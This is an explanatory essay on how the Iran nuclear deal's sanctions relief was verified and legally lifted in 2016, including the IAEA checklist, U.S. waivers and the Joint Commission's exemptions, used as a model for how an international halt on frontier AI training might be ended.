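# Verified sanctions relief in the Iran nuclear deal as a model for ending an AI halt

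## What were the Iran deal and its sanctions relief, and what would ending an AI halt mean?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement Iran reached with six powers and the European Union in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted a large part of the sanctions they had imposed because of that programme. The relief came on 16 January 2016, the day the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had completed a list of agreed steps.

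Some AI researchers want governments to halt the training of more capable AI systems until the risks are under control. Someone would have to decide when such a halt may end, and rivals who distrust one another will not take each other's word for it. In the Iran deal, rivals accepted an outside inspector's report as grounds for ending restrictions, at least for a while, and a similar arrangement could be useful for an AI halt. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded its limits, and in June 2026 Reuters called the deal effectively dead (*Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, 2026).

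### Enrichment and inspection

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which is of little direct use as fuel. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the useful isotope, and enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. It links thousands of them so that each passes slightly richer gas to the next. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for bombs. A power reactor needs only a little enrichment, and Iran's Bushehr plant runs on Russian uranium at 4.5 per cent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, as *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015) explains.

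The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. Iran had enriched to 20 per cent at Natanz and Fordow, its two enrichment sites, before an interim agreement in 2013, and it went to 60 per cent after the deal broke down. A weapon uses uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Most of the work of reaching that level is done while the percentage is still low, because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent 26 remain, at 20 per cent four remain, and at 60 per cent only two remain for every three atoms of uranium-235.

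The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that, by the agency's yardstick, this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, because inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the bombing, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran denies that it has ever sought a nuclear weapon.

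The 2015 negotiators thought in terms of breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. At the time, the US government estimated it at two to three months. Perkovich and colleagues estimated that the deal would extend it to twelve months for ten years.

Limits of this kind are of little use without inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that it has diverted none of the material. These checks can miss whatever the state doesn't declare. Iran built Natanz in secret until the site was exposed in 2002, and its underground plant at Fordow came to light only in 2009. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the ordinary safeguards agreement, addresses this weakness by giving inspectors wider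 access, especially to undeclared places.

If the agency eventually finds that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, it announces what it calls the Broader Conclusion. The January 2016 report confirmed only that Iran had carried out specified steps.

### The bargain

The deal has eight participants: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran. Resolution 2231, by which the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015, names them (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The list has legal weight because only a participant state may start "snapback", the procedure that brings the old UN sanctions back. The IAEA inspects and reports, but it is not a participant and has no seat on the Joint Commission, where the eight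 interpret the deal and hear complaints.

Most of Iran's commitments were numerical limits that inspectors could check. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and to enrich only with its oldest centrifuge model for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium (down from about 10,000 kg), and keep no uranium at Fordow.

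A second route to a bomb uses plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and Iran had nearly finished a reactor at Arak suited to producing it. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) records that Iran removed the reactor's core, filled it with concrete, and agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would not yield weapons-grade plutonium. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. Inspectors would monitor its production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its key centrifuge parts for 20, according to the deal's text in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015).

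The participants disagreed from the start about what they were trading. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that Iran now had a chance to prove that its nuclear programme was peaceful, and that Washington would keep its separate sanctions over terrorism and human rights. Iran's delegate, Gholamali Khoshroo, said the UN sanctions had been unjustified from the beginning because nobody had ever proved that the programme was anything but peaceful. Vitaly Churkin of Russia praised a gradual approach based on reciprocity. Liu Jieyi of China thought the ten years of implementation ahead would matter more than the agreement itself. Among the deal's critics, Chin and Lincy point out that after fifteen years Iran could make as much enriched uranium as it liked, including weapons-grade.

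### Three layers of sanctions

Iran faced three sets of sanctions, and each had its own owner.

The UN sanctions came from Security Council resolutions, which bind every member state. Resolution 2231 ended those resolutions once the Council received the IAEA's report. Some restrictions stayed in another form: an arms embargo for up to five years, curbs on missile technology for up to eight, and control over nuclear purchases for ten. By Chin and Lincy's count, 36 of the 121 people and organisations on the UN blacklist were removed on the first day.

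European sanctions had kept Iranian oil and gas out of the EU and cut most financial ties, including Iranian banks' access to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. The EU ended these economic and financial measures in January 2016. It was due to lift a smaller group, aimed at nuclear proliferation, in October 2023 or on the Broader Conclusion, whichever came first, but never did. Debevoise's law firm note *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports that the participants took no action on the October date, on the ground that Iran was failing to comply.

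American sanctions on Iran are of two kinds. Primary sanctions forbid Americans to do business with Iran, and they stayed almost wholly in force under the deal, with exceptions for such things as passenger aircraft, carpets and food. Secondary sanctions target foreigners. Washington cannot simply order a French bank to stop lending to an Iranian refinery, but it can threaten to shut the bank out of the American financial system, and banks facing that threat seldom keep doing business with Iran.

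The 2016 relief applied to secondary sanctions. The US government suspended them by executive waiver, left the underlying laws in place, and promised to ask Congress to repeal those laws at a later stage. In June 2026, US officials read out a draft memorandum with Iran that would also waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

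### The deal's life in dates

The return of UN sanctions in 2025 is the most disputed event in the chronology. Britain, France and Germany (the "E3") told the Security Council that Iran was in significant breach, citing its enrichment and its lack of openness about stockpiles, among other things. That notice started a 30-day countdown, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* (Davenport, 2025) treats the sanctions as restored. China and Russia reject the legitimacy of the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). Iran's Foreign Ministry holds that the deal's provisions have expired, according to *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival* (Iran Daily).

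| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Iran, six powers and the EU conclude the deal | The Iran Primer |
| 20 July 2015 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 2231 | United Nations |
| 18 October 2015 | Adoption Day: the deal takes effect and Iran begins to cut back | Chin and Lincy |
| 16 January 2016 | Implementation Day: the IAEA reports the steps complete and the first round of relief begins | Chin and Lincy |
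| 2018 | The United States leaves and reimposes its sanctions | Reuters |
| 2019 | Iran begins to breach the limits | Reuters |
| 18 October 2023 | Transition Day passes without the second round of relief | Debevoise |
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations | The Straits Times |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States strike nuclear sites in a 12-day war | AFP |
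| 28 August 2025 | The E3 start snapback | Jenner & Block |
| 28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return, on the Western reading | Davenport |
| 18 October 2025 | Termination Day: Iran declares the deal's provisions at an end | Iran Daily |
| 28 February 2026 | A second war with the United States and Israel begins | AFP |
| Mid-June 2026 | Washington and Tehran agree on a memorandum to end the war | AP |
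| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board refers Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 | AFP |
| November 2026 | Iran tells the IAEA that inspections cannot resume under US military threat | JNS |

### Limits and penalties

The Iran deal involved two kinds of restriction. A limit caps the hazardous activity itself, as the deal did with enrichment level (3.67 per cent), stockpile (300 kg) and centrifuges (5,060). A penalty is a measure, such as an oil embargo or a banking ban, that others impose because of the activity. Diplomats speak of "lifting restrictions" for both, but the deal treated them differently. In January 2016 the penalties were lifted after the IAEA issued its certificate (a verifier's formal report that a party has met listed conditions), which gave Iran access to trade and money. The limits stayed, and would have expired on fixed dates, after eight, ten or fifteen years,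 without a further certificate.

An AI halt is a limit, so ending one corresponds to lifting the Iran deal's limits on nuclear activity, which the negotiators set to expire on fixed dates.

### An AI halt, a compute cap and what lifting them would mean

An AI halt is an agreed stop or cap on the training of more capable frontier AI systems. Frontier systems are the most advanced general-purpose models of the day. Training is the stage at which a system acquires its abilities by processing huge amounts of data. A compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train one system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

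The fullest draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Since a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors would track the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. People could go on using existing AI systems, but the cap would have forbidden training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B,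 both released before the draft appeared, which took roughly four and five times the permitted computation.

A compute cap, like the 3.67 per cent enrichment ceiling, is a number that inspectors can check in place of a danger they cannot observe directly. Physics fixes the enrichment that a bomb requires, but better algorithms and data keep raising what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They would therefore also restrict some AI research and let the parties change the thresholds later.

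Governments could raise the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP and keep the inspections, keep the cap and license one particular training run above it, or end the whole arrangement. A relaxation condition is whatever must hold before they take any of these steps. For Scher and colleagues, superintelligence must first be safe to develop, which they think could take decades. Because each step loosens the limit itself, a verifier's mistake would be more serious than in the Iran deal. If the IAEA had been wrong in January 2016, Iran would have regained trade too early, but the caps on enrichment would still have been legally in force and inspectors would still have been in the country. A mistaken certification at the end of an AI halt would permit the dangerous training itself.

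An AI agreement could also have penalties. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions and visa bans against states that refuse to cooperate, along with export controls on chips. Governments could lift those once an inspector reported that the state was complying, much as they lifted the sanctions on Iran. This is the closest match between the two cases, but it would not end the halt, because the cap would stay in place.

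No binding international halt on frontier AI was in force in early October 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for one did not yet exist. They also list the drawbacks of a halt: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspection, and some added risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable and see no other adequate way to reduce it. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or expects safety research to keep pace with the technology, has much less reason to accept them.

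## How did an IAEA report lift the sanctions on one day in 2016?

If governments agreed to end an AI halt based on an inspector's report, they would have to decide who must act on the report and whether anyone could still refuse. The Iran negotiators settled this six months before the IAEA's report. By October 2015 the UN Security Council, the European Union and the US government had adopted most of the legal acts that would lift their sanctions, each to take effect only once the IAEA had verified a fixed list of Iranian steps. When the IAEA reported on 16 January 2016, nobody had to renegotiate the terms of relief.

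### Preparing the relief

*Annex V* of the deal, published by the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, set the order of events. It put Adoption Day 90 days after the Security Council endorsed the deal, which made it 18 October 2015. After that, Iran had to notify the IAEA that it would apply the Additional Protocol provisionally from Implementation Day. The EU had to adopt a regulation ending its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, and the United States had to issue waivers, both to take effect on Implementation Day.

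The EU and the United States acted on Adoption Day. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), the new EU regulations entered into force on 19 October 2015 but applied only from 16 January 2016, so for three months they had no effect on companies. In *Preparing for Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, President Barack Obama (2015) told four departments to get ready. The State Department issued the waivers, which would take effect when the Secretary of State, John Kerry, confirmed that Iran had carried out its steps, as verified by the IAEA.

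An interim agreement of November 2013 gave Iran limited sanctions relief for a fixed term of six months, which the negotiators kept extending. In the summer of 2015 they extended it to 7 July, then to 10 July, then to 13 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2016). The 2015 deal set no date for Implementation Day, so Iran could bring it forward by working faster. The law firm Steptoe had expected verification in the spring or summer of 2016, but Iran was ready 90 days after Adoption Day.

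The sanctions could have hindered this work. UN resolutions restricted nuclear trade with Iran, but Iran had to send most of its enriched uranium abroad and needed foreign help to convert part of the Fordow plant. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* therefore exempted both activities and let the Council's sanctions committee approve other transfers that the listed steps required.

Under paragraph 14 of Annex V, the IAEA verifies Iran's steps on Implementation Day and the other participants "simultaneously" lift their sanctions. Iran nevertheless did its physical work first, while most sanctions still applied, and had to trust that the texts the other side had published would take effect. The dismantled centrifuges went into storage at Natanz, where Iran could recover them, but it could not take back the 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material it shipped to Russia (World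 Nuclear News, *Implementation day for JCPOA*). The other participants gave up nothing beyond the interim relief until inspectors had checked the work.

### The checklist

Paragraph 15 of Annex V lists Iran's steps in twelve numbered items. Iran had to complete the first eleven before sanctions relief and had another year for the twelfth, clearing surplus centrifuges and equipment out of Fordow. On the first anniversary of Implementation Day, the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) noted that the IAEA had announced this work complete.

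The certificate is a short IAEA report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/INF/2016/1, 2016). In it, Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, confirmed each of the eleven items in order, using the annex's numbering. He gave no overall verdict on Iran's nuclear programme. The table gives the report's main contents. An IR-1 is Iran's oldest centrifuge model, and a cascade is a group of centrifuges linked by pipes.

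| Item | What the IAEA confirmed as of 16 January 2016 | What made it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 Arak reactor | Reactor vessel removed, its openings filled with concrete; existing fuel in storage | Inspectors could see the concrete and monitor the stored fuel |
| 15.2 Heavy water | No more than 130 tonnes | Iran declared its stock and output, and inspectors monitored both |
| 15.3 Natanz | No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades; no enrichment above 3.67 per cent | Inspectors could count the machines; the surplus stood in one monitored hall |
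| 15.4 Centrifuge research | Tests within agreed limits, such as one cascade of ten IR-4 machines; no accumulation of enriched uranium | Inspectors could count the machines and see the welded pipes |
| 15.5 Fordow | No nuclear material; no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, all in one wing | Inspectors could count the machines and look for uranium |
| 15.6 Enrichment plans | Long-term plan delivered; method for measuring centrifuge performance agreed | The agency had the documents |
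| 15.7 Uranium stock | No more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent | Inspectors could weigh and sample it |
| 15.8 Centrifuge production | No new IR-1 machines, since Iran had more than 500 spares | Inspectors could count the spares |
| 15.9 Transparency | Arrangements complete for monitoring at each site | The agency was a party to the arrangements |
| 15.10 Additional Protocol | Iran's notice that it would apply the protocol, and a rule on early design information for new facilities | The agency had the notices |
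| 15.11 Centrifuge parts | Inventory of rotor tubes and bellows; declaration of the sites and equipment that make them | Inspectors could count and number the declared parts and monitor the equipment |

Iran was allowed to keep 6,104 centrifuges, 5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. Natanz alone had held more than 16,000, according to Davenport's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. The 300 kg limit applies to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Because each uranium atom in it is bonded to six fluorine atoms, 300 kg of the gas contains only about 203 kg of uranium.

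For several items, the negotiators had chosen physical changes that an inspector could check without judging Iran's intentions. Centrifuge research was the hardest case. Iran wanted to keep testing newer machines with uranium, and any working centrifuge separates uranium gas into an enriched stream and a depleted one. Iran therefore welded the pipes so that the two streams flowed back together and nobody could draw off either. At an older research cascade, it removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

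The plant at Fordow kept six cascades. Iran had adapted two to make stable isotopes, which are not radioactive. Of the other four, two were spinning and two were idle. The IAEA confirmed that the site held no nuclear material and that Iran had removed the pipes that would let gas pass between those four cascades.

The ceiling on enrichment is harder to check because the level can change at any time. Inspectors used to ship samples to the agency's laboratories, which took three weeks or more. For the deal, the agency installed a new monitor on the pipes at Natanz. A detector measures the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off as the gas flows past, while pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas there is in total. Comparing the two gives the enrichment level around the clock. IAEA seals on the equipment reveal tampering, according to World Nuclear News. When the inspectors confirmed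 on 16 January that enrichment was below the ceiling, the monitor had little to measure because the main plant at Natanz was not enriching any uranium that day, according to a footnote in the IAEA's report.

Other items depended on what Iran chose to declare. Rotor tubes and bellows are the key moving parts of a centrifuge, and a state with a hidden stock of them could build a hidden plant. To meet item 15.11, Iran handed over an inventory, and inspectors counted and numbered the parts on it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group critical of the deal, objected that the agency had not determined whether the inventory was complete and had no means of doing so. The objection is sound, because inspectors can be sure of the number when they count 5,060 centrifuges in a hall, but they can't learn whether Iran kept parts back by counting the ones it presented.

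The same institute disputed how much the completed steps had lengthened Iran's breakout time. On the evening of 16 January, Kerry (2016), in *Secretary of State Kerry's Remarks on Implementation Day*, put it at a year or more. The institute estimated 7 to 13 months, and reached the lower figure by assuming that Iran would reinstall the more advanced centrifuges it had stored at Natanz. Storage under seal is easy to verify, but destroying the machines would have lengthened the breakout time further.

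### Saturday 16 January 2016

Officials had first planned the announcement for Saturday morning in Vienna, where the IAEA is based, but it did not come then. The Washington Post, in a text archived by News Sniffer, took the delay as a sign that officials still had last-minute issues to resolve. When reporters asked whether the deal would take effect that day, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said they were trying and Kerry said they were working on it, according to WHYY's *Top US, Iranian envoys eye end of sanctions against Iran*. Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, had made an unscheduled trip to Vienna. A photograph in The Iran Primer's *Implementation Day* shows Kerry and Zarif talking in a hallway as the negotiations neared their end.

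So people were still negotiating on a day when, on paper, only inspectors had work left. Kerry thanked reporters for their patience and mentioned "some of the delays" without explaining them. A prisoner exchange between Iran and the United States, which Kerry described as a separate track, also ran into trouble that weekend. According to MPR News' *Americans freed by Iran begin journey home; deal took time* (2016), an Iranian military official misunderstood whether the wife and mother of Jason Rezaian, a Washington Post reporter, could fly out with him, and then the Swiss crew had to take a mandatory rest. These problems held up the prisoners' plane but had no bearing on whether the sanctions would end.

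Amano released his report late on Saturday evening. Rockwood (2016), a former lawyer at the IAEA, wrote the next day that it ended the UN sanctions "with immediate effect". The Security Council had arranged this in July 2015 through Resolution 2231. In paragraph 5 it asked the director general to report as soon as the agency had verified items 15.1 to 15.11, and in paragraph 7 it decided that seven earlier resolutions on Iran would end "upon receipt" of that report. The Council normally needs a new resolution to lift sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. For Iran, the members had already voted, so no government could hold up the end of the UN sanctions in January to demand further concessions.

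The IAEA's own 35-member board did not have to approve the finding either. Amano sent the report to the board and the Security Council at the same time. The lifting of the UN sanctions therefore depended entirely on whether one international official and his inspectors judged the list complete.

The EU and the United States each kept a formal step for themselves. EU governments had decided in October that their relief would apply from the day they took note of Amano's report. The Council of the European Union (2016), where those governments meet, had a draft ready with the day in January left blank. In *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/37* (Council of the European Union, 2016), the governments noted that Amano had presented the report that day and put the October measures into effect. In *Statement by Secretary Kerry*, Kerry (2016) took two sentences to confirm that the IAEA had verified Iran's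 steps and to declare the American commitments in effect.

These steps made it legally possible for the EU or the United States to refuse relief, though they required neither a second inspection of Iran nor an opinion on the first. If either had refused, its sanctions would have stayed in place while the UN's ended. Iran would have gained little from the UN's relief alone, because American sanctions did the most to keep foreign banks away.

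Zarif and Mogherini then declared in a joint statement that Iran had fulfilled its commitments and that the sanctions over its nuclear programme were lifted (IRNA, *Zarif, Mogherini read joint statement to declare start of JCPOA*). Amano was more cautious, saying that Iran had completed the "necessary preparatory steps" to start implementing the deal and that his inspectors could now begin monitoring Iran's commitments under it (IAEA, 2016).

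### Terminating, suspending and waiving

The UN, the EU and the United States had done legally different things, although the joint statement described all their sanctions as "lifted". Terminating a sanction ends the legal text behind it. Suspending a sanction leaves the text on the books without effect. Waiving a sanction leaves the law in force, but an official uses a power granted in that law to exempt certain dealings from it, usually for a limited time.

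The UN Security Council's seven resolutions on Iran's nuclear program lost their force, although narrower restrictions replaced them and snapback could revive six of them. Within a day the Council had also removed Bank Sepah, an Iranian bank whose assets had been frozen since 2007, from its sanctions list.

EU sanctions rested on a decision, in which the member governments state a common policy, and a regulation, which binds companies and banks directly. For most economic sanctions, the EU terminated the provisions of the regulation and suspended the matching provisions of the decision until the deal's next milestone, Transition Day. European banks were no longer bound by the terminated rules, but the governments had only paused the policy behind them and could revive it without writing a new one. Steptoe's *JCPOA Implementation Day Ushers in Extensive, but Still Risk-Fraught, Iran Sanctions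 Relief* nonetheless judged the European relief "more sweeping" than the American.

The United States used three instruments, all aimed almost entirely at secondary sanctions:

- The State Department's waivers of four sanctions laws took effect. They allowed foreigners to buy Iranian oil, insure Iranian ships and deal with Iranian banks, among other things.
- Obama revoked four executive orders and part of a fifth. An executive order is an instruction that a president issues on his own authority.
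- The Treasury took names off its blacklists. Foreigners could now deal with more than 400 listed people and organisations, including Iran's central bank, while more than 200 others stayed off limits, according to the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2016).

American officials also made clear that only the nuclear sanctions had been lifted. On 17 January, one day after the relief began, the Treasury imposed new sanctions on eleven people and entities over Iran's ballistic missiles, as Davenport reported.

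A waiver is weaker than a repeal because it leaves the law in place. A later president could end a waiver by declining to sign the next one, whereas bringing back repealed sanctions laws would have required a majority in both houses of Congress. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) explains that several of the waivers generally ran for 120 or 180 days and that the Secretary of State would renew them as necessary. So a company planning to develop an Iranian gas field over twenty years had a legal assurance that lasted four to six months.

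Revoking the executive orders was no more permanent, since a later president could reissue them. Obama also left in place the national emergency over Iran that the orders were based on, so a successor would not have had to declare a new one.

Washington did not offer a repeal because the president cannot repeal a law and Congress was unwilling to. In May 2015, Congress had passed an act that gave it time to review the deal, although it never passed a law to block it. On 13 January 2016, three days before Implementation Day, the House of Representatives voted 191 to 106 for a bill that would have made it harder to take Iranian banks off the blacklist. The House annulled the vote the same day, reportedly over procedure, but the result showed how many members wanted less relief.

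However well Iran performed on the eleven items, it could not meet Congress's test for permanently ending the sanctions. Under a 2010 act, most of the sanctions in that act and two later ones would end for good if the president certified that Iran had stopped supporting terrorism and had given up and verifiably dismantled its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles. Amano's inspectors had counted centrifuges and weighed uranium, but they had no mandate to certify anything about terrorism, and the deal did not limit missiles. A waiver under the same act, however, required only a finding that it served the national interest, according to the Congressional Research Service.

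The Obama administration therefore promised only that on Transition Day, in October 2023 at the latest, the United States would "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate" to end the laws. This committed whichever administration was then in office to ask Congress, which had itself promised nothing.

Waivers had advantages for Washington too. The Congressional Research Service describes the ability to tighten and ease sanctions quickly as essential to using them well, and a president who suspected Iran of cheating could have restored the pressure without waiting for Congress. Supporters of the deal could present this as protection against Iranian bad faith, though Iran had no comparable protection against the United States. Kerry needed the IAEA's report to put the first waivers into effect, but even after a favourable report, the Secretary of State could decline to renew them if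 he no longer found them to be in the American interest.

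## What did the verifier leave to judgement, to politics or to the calendar?

The IAEA's report of January 2016 confirmed only that Iran had completed eleven listed steps. The participants in the deal decided in private meetings what some of the limits meant, and they had agreed in advance to work towards closing the inquiry into whether Iran had once worked on a bomb. Ruling out hidden nuclear activity would have required a second, harder certificate, which the IAEA never issued. The limits on enrichment were to end on fixed dates, whatever the inspectors found.

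### The Joint Commission

Inspectors could weigh uranium, but the Joint Commission decided which uranium counted. Each of the deal's eight participants had one vote on the commission, and nearly every decision needed consensus, so Iran and the United States could each block any reading of the deal they disliked. The commission met at least once a quarter, and its work stayed confidential unless its members chose otherwise. Under the text of the deal, which the UN Security Council attached to Resolution 2231, it could approve research on uranium-metal fuel or prototypes of new centrifuges, and it could give guidance on any other matter that came up.

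The IAEA told its board and the Security Council what its inspectors had found. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) quotes the agency's statement that it had "verified and monitored Iran's implementation of its nuclear-related commitments". The director general could also report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern. But only a participant in the deal could call a shortfall a breach and bring it to the commission.

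If the agency suspected secret work at a site Iran had not declared, it had to give its reasons and ask for an explanation, and it could then request access. Iran and the agency had 14 days to reach an arrangement. If they failed, the commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three more days to carry it out. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five of the votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Two safeguards specialists, Hibbs and Persbo (2015), judged in *Verification in Iran* that 24 days would be too short to remove traces of uranium. They thought Iran might be able to remove a few centrifuges that had never held uranium without being detected.

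### The 2016 dispute over exemptions

On 1 September 2016, two analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, reported that Iran had met most of its conditions on Implementation Day but not all of them. The Joint Commission, they wrote, had secretly made exceptions beforehand:

- Low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste did not count towards the 300 kg limit.
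- Some uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent could stay in Iran as laboratory contamination, because the commission judged it unrecoverable.
- Iran could keep using 19 hot cells that were larger than the deal allowed. A hot cell is a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material.
- Iran could store surplus heavy water in Oman before it had found a buyer.

Landay (2016), in *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal*, reported for Reuters the charge that the exemptions were meant to help Iran meet the deadline for sanctions relief. A senior official had told those making the charge that, without the exemptions, some Iranian facilities would have been out of compliance on that date.

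The State Department (2016) answered the same day. Its spokesman, John Kirby, said that nobody had loosened the rule on uranium stocks and that Iran had never crossed 300 kg. According to Albright and Stricker's *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, he also said the limit applied to "usable" uranium, meaning material that Iran could enrich further. They replied that this might be defensible, but nobody had said who decided what was usable, or on what technical basis.

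The administration had the stronger argument on hot cells. Technicians use these chambers to extract medical isotopes but could also use them to separate small amounts of plutonium from spent fuel, so the deal limited new and existing cells to six cubic metres for 15 years unless the Joint Commission approved larger ones. Two days before the IAEA's report, the commission approved 19 existing cells at Tehran and Karaj, which range from about 9 to 47 cubic metres by the dimensions in its decision (Joint Commission, 2016). The approval covered only listed uses, mostly medical and industrial isotopes, and depended on continuing IAEA verification. Albright and Stricker had asked whether inspectors regularly visited the cells, but the published decision doesn't show how often they went.

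The uranium waste is a harder case, because the deal exempted certain kinds of fuel from the 300 kg limit but did not mention waste. The commission relied on its general power to give guidance. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2016) later quoted the clause on solid waste, which excluded contaminated material "deemed unrecoverable" from the stockpile as long as Iran built no facility to recover it for 15 years. The IAEA could then truthfully confirm that Iran's stock was within the limit. Outsiders who read the January report could not know that the participants had narrowed what the limit covered.

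The waste probably held too little uranium to bring Iran much closer to a bomb. A former IAEA safeguards official told Albright and Stricker that it might hold more than 100 kg of low-enriched uranium, perhaps considerably more. At 3.5 per cent enrichment, 100 kg of uranium contains 3.5 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. Albright and Stricker worried more that each exemption would make the next harder to refuse.

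The next request came soon. Iran had closed a plant at Esfahan that turned enriched uranium gas into powder, but uranium remained in its pipes and tanks and did count towards the limit. In July 2016 Russia's envoy in Vienna, Vladimir Voronkov, told the news agency TASS that the uranium in pipes and other equipment exceeded the 300 kg limit. This is hard to reconcile with Kirby's answer seven weeks later, unless the two men were counting different things.

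In January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) settled how to count the uranium left in the equipment. Iran would flush the equipment with depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, until the output was no more enriched than natural uranium. Once the IAEA had verified this, any uranium still in the equipment would count as unrecoverable. During the flushing, for up to 120 days, neither the leftover uranium nor the output would count towards the limit. Albright, in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran’s Hold Up Material*, warned that the uranium might not mix completely. The procedure still improved on the earlier waste decision because it gave inspectors something to measure.

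By then the earlier decisions were public. On 23 December 2016 the IAEA circulated eight of the commission's documents at the request of the EU's Mogherini, who coordinated the commission. Her office called them mere "clarifications", according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran's Foreign Ministry published seven on its website that day, to stop what IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016) called baseless reports in the Western media. The documents confirmed the main decisions that Albright and Stricker had described, but the two sides still disagreed about whether these were exemptions.

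The secrecy around the exemptions did more damage than the exempted uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* considered the reported exemptions minor but pointed out that the commission could grant larger ones without the public learning of them. On Implementation Day, the administration had confidentially briefed Congress on the main decisions. Some experts defended the secrecy as normal in arms control, or feared that Iran would abandon the deal if its difficulties became public. But the participants published the decisions less than a year after making them, and Iran stayed in the deal.

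Some officials and experts also complained that the IAEA's reports had become too thin. The Iran Primer noted that the agency's September 2016 report did not cover every restriction in detail. Laura Holgate, the US envoy to the agency, replied that the necessary detail depended on what inspectors observed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, September 30*. Her answer is reasonable for a limit that Iran is comfortably meeting, but when a limit depends on a confidential definition, an outsider needs both the figure and the definition to check compliance.

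### The heavy-water overruns

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium suitable for weapons, as the original Arak reactor would have done. The deal estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until the rebuilt reactor was running and required Iran to make any excess "available for export to the international market". Western governments treated 130 tonnes as a ceiling, but the wording also allowed a looser reading, under which Iran only had to offer the surplus for sale.

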